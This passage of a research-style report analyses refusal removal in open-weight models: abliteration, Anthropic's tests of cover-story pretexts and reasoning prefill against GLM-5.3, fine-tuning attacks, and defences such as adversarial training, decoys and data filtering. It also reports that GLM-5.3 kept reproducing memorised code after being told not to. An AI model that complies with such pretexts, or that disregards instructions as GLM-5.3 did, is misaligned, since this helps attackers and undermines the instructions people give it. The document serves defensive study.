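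The dates explain most of the disagreement. Mythos Preview appeared around mid-April, four months before GLM-5.3's announcement. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with an American model from the spring, and CAISI compared it with the best available in September. Both results are consistent with a lag of four or five months. The previous version, GLM-5.2, had a similar lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model, released in June, about as good at cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. GLM-5.2 was also one of the two open models in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the source of the British estimate of four to seven months.

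In a later test, Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In another, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model.

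Memorised code could inflate such scores for all models. Irregular separately tested whether the model could find bugs planted in open-source code, and about 80% of the successful runs it examined drew on code that the model had memorised. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when the researchers told it not to. Closed models had also relied on memorised code, so it doesn't obviously favour GLM-5.3 in a comparison. Chrome's JavaScript engine is open source too, although remembering the code is probably more useful for finding a bug than for building a working exploit.

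Many assessors roughly agree that GLM-5.3 is capable, so Anthropic's interest is not a good reason to doubt it. That interest matters more when judging the claim that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards".

### What the edit added

Anthropic tested three ways of getting past GLM-5.3's refusals in a simulated world, with 50 trials of each.

| Method | What the attacker needs | GLM-5.3 complied |
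|---|---|---|
| A cover story that the attack is an authorised security exercise | ordinary access to the model | 64% |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning as if it had already agreed | control over the beginning of the model's own text | 92% |
| Abliteration | the weights | 100% |

Of these methods, only abliteration is refusal removal. A false explanation in plain words worked in 32 of 50 trials. Supplying the start of the model's reasoning worked in 46, and abliteration worked in all 50, so it added little. If those last two methods were equally effective, a difference of four or more would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Irregular used the official, unedited model, which refused none of the thirteen simulated attacks.

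The edit has practical advantages that 50 short trials wouldn't show. It lasts, so the user doesn't have to keep up a pretence that the model might reject partway through a long task. It also works for people who don't know how to phrase a request. According to Vonk, Anthropic's edited version refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, while the original had refused more than 90%. Its score on science questions didn't fall, though these are a weak test of a model meant for attacks with many steps.

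The phrase "without meaningful safeguards" also seems overstated, since the original model refused over 90% of openly harmful requests and Z.ai had spent two weeks on its safeguards. But those safeguards fail against anyone willing to lie to the model. None of the three methods worked on Claude models with their safeguards on, but two of them couldn't have, because Anthropic doesn't let customers write the start of Claude's reasoning and doesn't publish its weights. Only the cover story allows a comparison of how the two companies trained their models to refuse, and Claude clearly did better against it.

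People have quoted two prices for the edit. Vonk reports that Anthropic used about 2,200 hours of processor time, which cost roughly $4,400. The summary of Vonk's post gives $1,200, based on a footnote in which Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 hours. Both figures work out to $2 an hour.

Either price is hundreds of times the $5 that Arditi and colleagues estimated for a 70-billion-parameter model. GLM-5.3 is much bigger, with weights that fill 141 files, and Anthropic's total may include a lot of trial and error. The price would still hardly deter a criminal group, and most users would not have to pay it, because modified versions were online within days of the release. Running the model is a more lasting expense because it takes data-centre hardware, while using a false cover story costs nothing.

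### The search for victims

If a model as capable as GLM-5.3 was freely available from late August, there should eventually be victims. On 6 October, more than a month after its release, Nathan Lambert replied to Anthropic that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert writes the AI newsletter Interconnects and has campaigned for open models. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that he thought the lack of attributed attacks weakened the case for banning open models.

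How much it weakens the case depends on how likely anyone was to trace such an attack. Let $h$ be the probability, judged beforehand, that someone had used the model in a serious attack by then, and $d$ the probability that such an attack would have been publicly traced to the model. If there has been no report, the probability becomes

$$\frac{h\,(1-d)}{1-hd}.$$

Suppose $h$ is 50%. If investigators trace 80% of such attacks within weeks, the absence of reports lowers the probability to 17%. If they trace 10%, the probability falls only to 47%.

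$d$ is probably low for most attacks. Z.ai can't see what people do with downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. The victim sees commands arriving over the network and may never learn whether a person or a model chose them, let alone which model. Victims can take months to notice an intrusion, and many never publish the details. Lambert's point is much stronger against predictions of a disaster, because a prolonged failure of hospitals or power grids would attract many investigators. It is some evidence that GLM-5.3 didn't cause anything on that scale in its first five or six weeks.

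Official reports since then describe more harm but give little detail about individual models. On 3 November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Software companies were already fixing far more flaws than before, partly because AI was finding them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers' use of such flaws.

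Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The agency attributed the rise to attackers combining automated hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The victims came from several sectors. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). The framework the NCSC considered most prominent was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

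This is observed harm, and it is evidence against the broad reading of Lambert's reply, that open models weren't contributing to serious attacks. It doesn't contradict his narrower claim that nobody had traced such an attack to GLM-5.3. The rise began within weeks of the model's release, which suggests a link. But the hacking frameworks were spreading too, and the NCSC also attributes the rise to resellers, who give attackers illicit access to models that a company still hosts and controls, but not to the weights.

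The agency also maintained that the tools gave the attackers no new capability and that none of the weaknesses were new. It described attacks that were faster, cheaper and more persistent. That still counts as uplift, because someone who can try a known weakness on a thousand networks in a night will do more damage than someone who can try it on ten. But the tests of GLM-5.3 were designed to detect a different kind of uplift. Trying known weaknesses one after another may not require the very capable model needed to build a new browser exploit.

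The NCSC's wording also doesn't connect the attacks to refusal removal. "Open models" could mean edited copies, official releases or both. Many attackers may not have needed edited copies. Security professionals wrote these frameworks for authorised tests of their clients' defences, so the frameworks' instructions to a model may already describe the work as legitimate. Much the same cover story got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% of Anthropic's trials.

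An investigator who seized an attacker's server could check whether the model had been abliterated by comparing its weights with the official release. Abliteration changes the weights in a regular, low-rank pattern, which the comparison would reveal. Without the model file, the victim can't tell an attack by an edited model from one by an original model that the attacker tricked with a false pretext.

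## Attempts to prevent or limit refusal removal

Developers, hosting sites and lawmakers have looked for ways to stop people removing refusals, or at least to limit the spread of edited models. Developers have the best opportunity because they control the weights until release. After release, a hosting site can delete an upload and a developer can enforce its licence, but neither can do much about a file on someone's computer.

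### Refusing without the refusal direction

If a model's refusals depend on one direction, a developer can remove that direction during training and teach the model to refuse without it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues at Meta tried this on three small open-weight models in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024).

They found the direction in the usual way, removed it while the model processed a harmful request, and trained the model to refuse anyway. Training gradually changes the activations, so they recomputed the direction every four steps. They left it in place for some of the harmful requests, and mixed in harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model wouldn't start refusing everything. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

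$$\begin{aligned}L = &-p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{harmful request, direction removed})\big]\\ &-(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{harmful request})\big]\\ &-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{helpful answer}\mid\text{harmless request})\big],\end{aligned}$$

where $p$ is the probability of removing the direction. To reduce the first term, the model has to use other signs that a request is harmful.

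The researchers then ablated the direction in the trained models, using the corrected formula, which moves a prompt's component along that direction to the average for harmless prompts. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to 400 requests, averaged over three automatic judges.

| Model | Original | After ordinary refusal training | After training with the direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
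| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Ordinary refusal training on the same examples, without removing the refusal direction, hardly helped Llama, so its improvement came from training with the direction removed rather than from the extra examples. Training with the direction removed changed each model's MMLU score by less than a point and took about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning.

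The test is limited because its attack was nearly identical to the one used in training. The attack removed one averaged direction, and a model that has learned to manage without that direction might still fail against a different kind of edit. Young warns that defences built around estimating a direction may lose value if refusal removal stops relying on one. Heretic's default method, ARA, already works without one.

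Young also reviews two related defences. Some researchers replaced the usual short refusals, which begin with a stock phrase, with longer ones that spread the refusal signal over many tokens. Abliteration then lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in models without the defence. Another group randomly removed the refusal direction during training so that the model learned to rebuild its refusal, and reported that this reduced the success of attacks by about 95%. Like Yu and colleagues' results, these figures come from the people who designed the defences.

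### Decoys

A person removing refusals has to estimate the refusal direction from the model's activations, and a developer can try to spoil that estimate. One defence trains the model to add a second signal, at right angles to the refusal direction, to its activations on harmful prompts. The usual comparison of average activations picks up this decoy, so the edit removes it and leaves the refusal intact. Young reports that this cut the success rate of a Heretic edit on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%, but Russinovich (2026) notes in *Fool's Gold* that an attack adapted to the defence raised it back to 65%.

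Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, proposed a different use of decoys in that paper, published in August 2026. The method trains the model to give fluent answers with a crucial detail wrong when asked dangerous questions after someone has removed its refusals. It does not try to preserve the refusals themselves.

Russinovich first used a harmless string of text to test whether a model can learn to behave one way before an edit and another way after it. One version of Qwen3 14B learned to write the string while the training program simulated abliteration. It wrote the string in 0.55% of its answers before a real edit and in 99.98% afterwards. A second version, which learned the string without the simulation, wrote it in 78.31% of its answers before the edit and 0.14% afterwards. This difference is good evidence that training can make a behaviour depend on an edit.

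For the full defence, Russinovich collected dangerous requests that the original model always refused, and had an abliterated copy answer them. The copy also wrote the decoys, each meant to change one essential element of an answer, such as a quantity or the order of steps, and keep the rest. Russinovich then trained the model to favour the decoys under simulated abliteration. Other terms in the loss kept the released model's refusals and ordinary answers close to the original's.

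Russinovich tested the method on eight models with up to 122 billion parameters, using requests about chemical and biological hazards. Seven met the standards set in advance. After a fresh edit, a judge found fatal flaws in 51% to 90% of these models' answers to requests they hadn't seen in training, depending on the model. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in edited models without the defence. For the model with the 27-point increase, at least 24% of answers (51 minus 27) were fatally flawed even without the defence.

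The method makes the edited model risky to rely on, because nothing marks its wrong answers and acting on one wastes time and materials. The model can still give correct answers, however. With many attempts per question, Russinovich recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the tested prompts from Qwen3 14B, and for considerably more from some other models. The defence also assumes that the attacker has no independent source of correct information and that no undefended version of the model is public, so it could protect a new release but not a model people have already downloaded. It also doesn't affect anyone who tricks the unedited model with a false pretext.

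False instructions have risks of their own. A chemical procedure with one wrong quantity may be useless or dangerous in a different way, and Russinovich says that building decoys that fail safely is still an unsolved problem. A police trainer who edited the model for a lawful exercise would get the same unmarked errors as a terrorist. The method would also make most current tests unreliable. A judge that checks only for refusals would count the edit as a complete success, because the model answers everything.

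### Defences designed for fine-tuning

Before abliteration became common, researchers worried mainly that people would fine-tune models to be harmful, and built defences against that. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested whether these defences also stop abliteration. One defence, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still prefers to refuse afterwards. Another, SEAM, links harmful and ordinary abilities so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the whole model.

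Both assume that an attacker has to train the model to do something new. As Kuo and colleagues point out, a pretrained model already has much of the harmful knowledge, so an attacker may only need to remove the refusal. They compared five such defences on Llama 3.1 8B, using requests from the public BeaverTails set. Abliteration succeeded on 99% of requests in the undefended model and on 79% to 98% in the defended models for which they give a figure. The table includes two of the five defences and ART, Kuo and colleagues' own proposal, which simulates abliteration during training much as Yu and colleagues did.

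| Defence | Success of fine-tuning | Success of abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67% |

Each defence mostly helps against the attack it was designed for. Combining two of them helps against both attacks, but the model still answers two thirds of harmful requests after an edit.

The range of 79% to 98% probably overstates how often a single edited model would answer requests. Young notes that the test used up to 96 edits of each model and counted a request as answered if any edited version answered it. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the success rate against SEAM was 73% by this standard but 58% for a single edit chosen in advance. Against TAR, the rates were 26% and 6%.

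That 26% is also hard to reconcile with the 83% in the table, since both come from the same benchmark and base model. The undefended model scored higher in the later experiment too, at 99% against 85%, so the set-up had evidently changed. For a different set of requests, two of the paper's tables give 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same test of TAR. The finding that SEAM doesn't stop abliteration looks solid, but it is unclear how well TAR works.

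TAR training lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4, a loss that few developers would accept in a model they want people to use. ART raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11% on a very small Gemma model.

None of these studies shows how many companies use such defences in their releases. If many did, newer models should generally be harder to edit than older ones, but Young's comparison of the two found no such pattern.

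### Taking out the knowledge

In the earlier formula, $S = (1-r)\,q$, $r$ is the refusal rate and $q$ is the success rate on questions the model does answer. Most of the defences so far are meant to keep $r$ high after an edit. Russinovich's decoys instead lower $q$ by making the answers wrong. Filtering the training data also lowers $q$ for the chosen topics, because the model never learns the information it would need to answer correctly.

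Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering dangerous topics out of pretraining data prevents misuse more robustly than trying to make a finished model unlearn them, because a small amount of further training can undo the unlearning. OpenAI used filtering for its gpt-oss models, according to The Irish Times.

Filtering appears to work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text, which takes no specialised knowledge to write. Filtering is also poorly suited to computer security, because companies want their models to be good at programming, and much of what a model needs to repair a program would also help it to attack one. The AI-assisted attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 are therefore among the harms that filtering is least likely to prevent.

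Filtering can also miss dangerous documents, because datasets are so large that a developer can't be sure of finding them all. A model connected to a search engine can retrieve information that was filtered out of its training data. Kawin Ethayarajh, the Chicago researcher whom the *Financial Times* interviewed, also worries that a filtered model could be "naive" and fail to recognize malicious use. This matters less for a model whose refusals people will remove anyway. Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help with models that are already public.

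A developer can also decide not to publish the weights. A person close to Meta told the *Financial Times* that the company assesses its models' capabilities before release and withholds any model it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards. If those safeguards consist mainly of refusals, the assessment needs to cover the model with its refusals removed.

In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged technical safeguards for open-weight models "immature" overall. Researchers have since developed better ideas, but Kuo and colleagues' results give little reason to change that assessment.

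### Hugging Face's policy and one deleted model

Hugging Face doesn't ban uncensored models as such. The *Hugging Face Content Policy* entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes clauses against content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access" to systems and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The company can remove such content and suspend the account, and users who disagree can complain.

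Most abliterated models fall outside rules based on a model's intended purpose, because their makers removed refusals on every topic and people use the models for fiction as well as hacking. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that the tool "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing more.

Another part of Hugging Face's policy, according to ConductAtlas, requires people to take steps before uploading to reduce the risk that others will use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. When the *Financial Times* and the safety group Alice tested an edited Gemma 3, it wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. Read strictly, the requirement could therefore apply to many ordinary abliterated models. Thousands of them remain on the site, which suggests that Hugging Face doesn't interpret it that way.

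In early October 2026, the company took down an edited version of GLM-5.3, the Chinese model with strong hacking abilities. The uploader had used the model's name to advertise it as abliterated for offensive cyber work. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same person still had other models on the site, including a second abliterated GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting some conditions. Other people's models also remained, including some that their makers openly advertised for attacks. The makers of one claimed it had produced working ransomware in tests.

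Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed that model and not the others. It may have acted on a complaint, or found something in that upload that the others lacked. If the advertising was the reason, an uploader can easily comply by giving the same weights a plainer name. The removal shows that the company is willing to act in some cases, but it is poor evidence of consistent enforcement.

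Nvidia, the chipmaker, may soon be responsible for Hugging Face's rules. Stokel-Walker mentions the company's "purchase by Nvidia" but links to an announcement that Nvidia is to acquire it, so the deal may not have been complete by 11 November. The article doesn't report any resulting change of policy.

GitHub, which hosts Heretic's code, told the *Financial Times* that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns. It allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has "educational value" and benefits security researchers. Heretic only edits models, so it is further removed from an attack than such code is.

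### Originals, copies and repackagers

Each original model has an average of 2.4 copies under other accounts, and deleting one model or one account leaves those copies in place. The host would have to find each copy separately, and a copy's name might not mention the original.

A host might do better to start with the repackagers than with the producers. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. Removing everything those accounts had published would have taken down thousands of files and cut the average to about 1.1 copies per original. Going after the producers would have meant dealing with more than a thousand accounts.

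Closing the big repackagers' accounts would deprive lawful users of many files that have nothing to do with refusals, because these repackagers also convert ordinary models. A host could instead tell repackagers to skip models labelled as uncensored, but producers would then have a reason to drop the label.

Uncensored models have lawful uses too. Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, told NPR that they can help catch criminals and do cybersecurity research, and a researcher at NCITE, the counterterrorism consortium, said police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. The restriction would mostly affect beginners, because people who can compress a model themselves would lose little, whatever their purpose. That may be the aim if the worry is angry teenagers, but it would also affect novelists with old laptops.

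Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that this is different from offering the resulting models to everyone. The argument is reasonable, and it doesn't require a host to eliminate every copy, because a person who has to search for an hour may give up.

Others can quickly replace a repackager because the work is largely automatic. Users can also save models before a ban takes effect. When Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, banned those that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies, its users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models before the deadline. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they put the models on Hugging Face. Some collectors of uncensored language models would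 probably do the same, and for some edits they would need to save only a vector file small enough to email.

Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep Heretic available if sites like Hugging Face removed abliterated models, because he thinks restricting these models would leave unrestricted AI to the powerful.

### Licences and Meta's legal notice

In May 2026 the Heretic project received a legal notice on behalf of Meta. The project then posted a statement on Reddit, which Techyon summarises in *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. The project said it was "recanting" its derivatives of Llama and had removed them from every model repository it controls. It also criticised how Meta had developed Llama, and ended by wishing for AI to be "controlled by those who have always known what is best for humanity". Techyon reports this as a sincere commitment, but given the project's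 name, it is surely sarcastic.

Techyon doesn't say which terms Meta accused the project of breaking. Under Meta's Llama 3.2 licence, people own their modifications, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. Meta's power to end a licence is a stronger means of enforcement. According to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, Meta may terminate the Llama 3 licence for any breach, and the user must then delete the model and anything derived from it. The agreement doesn't specify whether the user first gets time to fix the breach, and how far a court would enforce it may depend on the country.

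The notice quickly removed some models from public view, since it targeted a project with a known leader and a reputation to protect, but it covered little of what is in circulation. Llama accounts for more than a quarter of the uncensored repositories in 10a Labs' count, and most of these belong to other people, many of whom use pseudonyms. The project didn't withdraw Heretic, which contains no part of Llama, and anyone can still run it on a Llama model. In response to the notice, the project also set up a copy of its code on Codeberg, a German site, and announced that more copies would follow. It said it was developing ways to keep its models available without depending on any one provider.

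When the *Financial Times* asked Google about an edited Gemma, the company called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and pointed to its pre-release safety evaluations. Some researchers voluntarily limit what they publish. Young, for example, released the edited models from the comparison of generations but withheld the five based on Google's Gemma 2 27B.

### Attention in Congress

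NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives in late April 2026, according to NPR, which cited Politico. In a video released by Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said the frightening part was how readily available such software was "on kind of the black market". In fact, people download most of it free from public websites run by well-known companies, often without an account. Legislatures could therefore regulate the hosts more easily, though they would have more difficulty treating the distribution as criminal.

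Samuel Hunter, NCITE's director of academic research, was more worried about the models' manner than the information they provided. He described some abliterated models as having a "bubbly persona" that praises a plan to build a bomb, and feared the effect on someone with no one else to talk to. Neither rules about dangerous knowledge nor filtering the training data would address that concern. NPR's report mentions no bill that followed from the demonstration.

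## Whether refusals would have been removed without this research

Hobbyists were publishing uncensored models about a year before Arditi and colleagues described the refusal direction in April 2024. They made these models by fine-tuning, which requires no knowledge of a model's internals. Uncensored models would therefore exist without the research, though they might be fewer or harder to make.

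### Training a model to answer everything

Lin and colleagues describe two kinds of fine-tuning that produce uncensored models. In the first, a hobbyist trains a model on harmful requests paired with answers. In the second, the hobbyist takes an ordinary collection of questions and answers, deletes every example in which the assistant refuses or moralises, and trains on the rest. The second method suits a base model such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has not been trained to refuse, because it teaches the model to hold a conversation without teaching it to refuse. This method produced one of the best-known uncensored models of 2023, a version of the chat model WizardLM.

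Undoing refusals that a company has already trained into a model takes a little more work. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes doing this to Meta's most heavily safety-trained models with one graphics processor and a budget of less than $200. Afterwards, the 70-billion-parameter model refused about 1% of harmful requests on two test sets and kept its abilities on two general benchmarks. The paper came out in October 2023, the same month as *Representation Engineering* by Zou and colleagues.

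The technique that made this affordable has a close mathematical relationship to abliteration. Instead of changing every entry of a weight matrix $W$, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains two thin matrices and adds their product:

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. If $d$ and $k$ are both 4,096 and $r$ is 8, the training has to find 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Abliteration's weight edit has the same form, with $r = 1$, $B = -\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and $A = \hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top W$. Fine-tuning finds the numbers by gradient descent on sample answers, while abliteration calculates them from the model's activations.

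### Money, data, skill and damage

By the summer of 2024, fine-tuning had become as cheap as ablation. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for less than 50 cents, and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Removing it from the smaller model took 30 minutes on a free Google service. Volkov estimates that this took hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. Much of the saving came from quantisation and faster training software, which people developed for fine-tuning in general.

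| Method | Model | Computing | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, up to 70B | under $200 in total | about 5,000 questions with answers |
| Fine-tuning, Volkov | Llama 3 8B | under $0.50 | 5,000 to 18,000 questions with answers |
| Fine-tuning, Volkov | Llama 3 70B | under $2.50 | 5,000 to 18,000 questions with answers |
| Ablation, Arditi and colleagues | a 70B model | under $5 | a few hundred prompts, no answers |

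The dollar figures are upper limits from different teams, so they don't show that fine-tuning was the cheaper method. Volkov expected ablation to need less computing because it involves no training, but at these prices the difference could hardly matter.

Ablation's clearer advantage is that it needs no sample answers. Someone who fine-tunes a model on harmful examples has to write them or get them from a model that already complies, but this obstacle is fairly small. When Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for comparison, they used only 243 harmful examples, and the training took about ten minutes. Once one person has collected the answers, others can reuse them, and Hugging Face already hosts ready-made datasets.

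Both methods required some Python at first. Volkov compared the damage done by ablation, ordinary LoRA training, and a newer kind of fine-tuning that alters activations. Arditi's team supplied the ablated weights. All three methods left scores on exam-style questions almost unchanged. However, Volkov measured harmfulness by counting attempts to answer, and warned that a model could score well while writing gibberish. Fine-tuning also teaches a model to imitate its training examples, so thousands of badly written answers could make it write worse.

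Some hobbyists evidently found ablation more convenient. Volkov notes that a high-quality edit of Llama 3 70B appeared publicly 20 days after Meta released the model, citing failspy's abliterated version. This is evidence of what hobbyists chose when they had both methods, but without ablation, one of them could have spent $2.50 on fine-tuning instead.

Sharing refusal removal as a small file didn't depend on the research either. Volkov pointed out that an attacker could distribute the result of fine-tuning as an adapter of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone could attach to their own copy of Llama. Suiche's refusal-removal files, which came two years later, were much smaller, but both kinds would be about as hard for a host to find.

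### Models that refuse little to begin with

Developers sometimes make refusal removal unnecessary by releasing models that rarely refuse. In 2024 Volkov observed that most open-weight models had no safety fine-tuning, citing GPT-J and Mistral 7B as examples. The major model families now usually have some safety fine-tuning, but it doesn't always make them refuse often.

The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the Chinese model that Anthropic examined in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of the tasks in offensive computer security or dual-use biology, which can serve medicine or weapons. It was only a few months behind the leading closed models on such tasks. AISI found that it was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at the time of its tests. So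 anyone who wanted a strong, compliant model for such work in the summer of 2026 could use an official release.

GLM-5.2 might still refuse to help someone who announced a crime, even though it refused none of these tasks. Its successor refused most openly harmful requests but none of Irregular's simulated attacks, so refusals seem to depend heavily on how a request is framed.

Refusal removal would matter more if developers made refusals harder to bypass through prompting. For GLM-5.2, the developer's choices seem to have mattered more than anything hobbyists did with the refusal direction.

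### Before and after Heretic

Heretic's release in late 2025 is the nearest thing to an experiment on how the tools affect the supply of uncensored models. In the 22 months before it, according to 10a Labs, producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month. In the following four and a half months they published about 338 a month. Producers used Heretic for 54% of the new originals in the first quarter of 2026. If that share held for the whole period after the release, the monthly output was

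$$338 \times 0.54 \approx 183 \text{ with Heretic}, \qquad 338 \times 0.46 \approx 155 \text{ by other methods}.$$

The monthly total rose by 249 models. Models made with Heretic account for 183 of these, or 73%. Models made with other methods rose from 89 to 155 a month, which accounts for the remaining 66.

That breakdown doesn't show what caused the rise, because some people who used Heretic would otherwise have edited a model by hand or fine-tuned one. If a quarter of the 183 would have appeared anyway, the tool added about 137 a month, or 55% of the rise. If half would have, it added about 92, or 37%. Nobody has surveyed the producers, so the actual fraction is unknown.

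There are signs that a substantial share of the models made with Heretic would not have been made without it. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 before Heretic to at least 1,055 after it, and the rate of newcomers rose from about 29 a month to about 92. People who tried Heretic were also more likely to continue. Just under half published only one model with it, compared with 69–75% of those who used fine-tuning methods, even though Heretic's users had had only a few months to publish a second. Heretic's users made 4.6 models each on average, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tuned on data with the refusals filtered out.

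The other methods also kept growing, which suggests that something besides Heretic was at work. The 132 models made with Heretic in November 2025 were 55.5% of that month's originals, so there were about 238 in total and 106 by other methods. For the average over the whole period to reach 338, the later months must have averaged

$$\frac{4.5 \times 338 - 238}{3.5} \approx 367.$$

If other methods had a 46% share, they would have produced about 169 of these. Their output therefore seems to have grown by more than half within a few months of the release of a tool that should have drawn people away from them.

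Part of that growth may be due to mislabelling. 21% of originals give no sign of the technique used, and another 17% are abliterated models with no tool named. Some of the recent ones could have been made with Heretic. If so, Heretic's share is higher than 54%, and the other methods grew less than they appear to have.

New open-weight models kept coming out around the same time, and each gave hobbyists something new to edit. Three problems with the data would also make the rise look steeper than it was. The earlier average covers 22 months and hides any growth within them, so the rate just before Heretic may have been well above 89. Models that their makers deleted before 10a Labs collected its data are missing, and the older ones had more time to disappear. Many models made with Heretic carry the tool's name as a tag, which makes them easier to find than a fine-tuned model with a vague description.

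A few enthusiasts can also greatly affect the total. The account that used Heretic on 72 base models in 79 days produced about 27 a month, or 15% of the 183. Its output is strong evidence that the tool is easy to use, but little evidence of how many people wanted the models.

Heretic probably caused a large part of the rise, perhaps half of it, but that is an estimate of the effect of automation, not of the research. When Heretic came out, the refusal direction had been public for about 18 months, with working code for nearly as long, and output had averaged only 89 a month, so publishing the finding didn't produce a surge on its own. The research still contributed to what followed, because Heretic's first version relied on the finding. But someone could also have written a one-command program around Volkov's kind of fine-tuning, with a public dataset built in, although it would have needed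 more memory and would have inherited the dataset's faults.

A better test of the effect of the research itself would compare the months before and after April 2024. But 10a Labs' data start in January 2024, which leaves less than four months for the earlier period, too few to establish a trend.

### Why applications grew earlier

The number of programs built on uncensored models began growing in mid-2025, several months before Heretic made editing easier. For that reason, 10a Labs credits the growth to Ollama rather than to easier editing. Uploads of uncensored models to Hugging Face, including copies, peaked later, at roughly 900 to 1,100 a month in early 2026.

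Heretic came too late to have caused the first acceleration, but abliteration could have contributed, since hobbyists had been making abliterated models by hand for a year. The models used are better evidence than the timing. Dolphin, the model family behind 30% of the applications, began with fine-tuning. 10a Labs attributes Dolphin's lead mainly to Ollama's registry, which lets developers add a Dolphin model to a program with a single command.

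Some of that 30% depends on the research. One recent Dolphin model, commissioned by a commercial AI service, combines fine-tuning with orthogonalisation, the weight edit that Arditi and colleagues described. The two methods have become hard to separate because a producer who wants few refusals can use both. Still, a model family that began in 2023 influenced what developers built more than the thousands of newer uploads did, and its main advantage was convenience.

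Four months may also be too short to see Heretic's influence on applications, because a developer has to hear of a model, find a compressed copy and write the program. Data from later in 2026 could show a second acceleration, which would be better evidence that the supply of edited models drives their use.

### The arguments over publishing

Arditi and colleagues considered the risk before they published. They accepted that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing refusals, but argued that it didn't substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because people could already fine-tune them. Volkov's prices support that argument on cost, but in hindsight "marginally" seems to understate how much the method reduced the skill needed. It requires only prompts, averages and some arithmetic, so it is easy to automate, and far more people took it up once Weidmann had done so.

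In November 2026, Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn". The article was about whether Hugging Face should host abliterated models, not whether to publish a finding about how refusal works. A researcher could consistently defend publishing the paper while disliking that people upload abliterated models.

Withholding the paper would probably not have delayed refusal removal for long. By the end of 2023, Zou and colleagues had released their code, and Panickssery and colleagues had weakened refusal in Llama 2 by subtracting a vector. The remaining step, projecting out the vector's direction instead of subtracting a fixed amount, is standard linear algebra. A delay of some months, perhaps a year, seems plausible, though there is no way to check.

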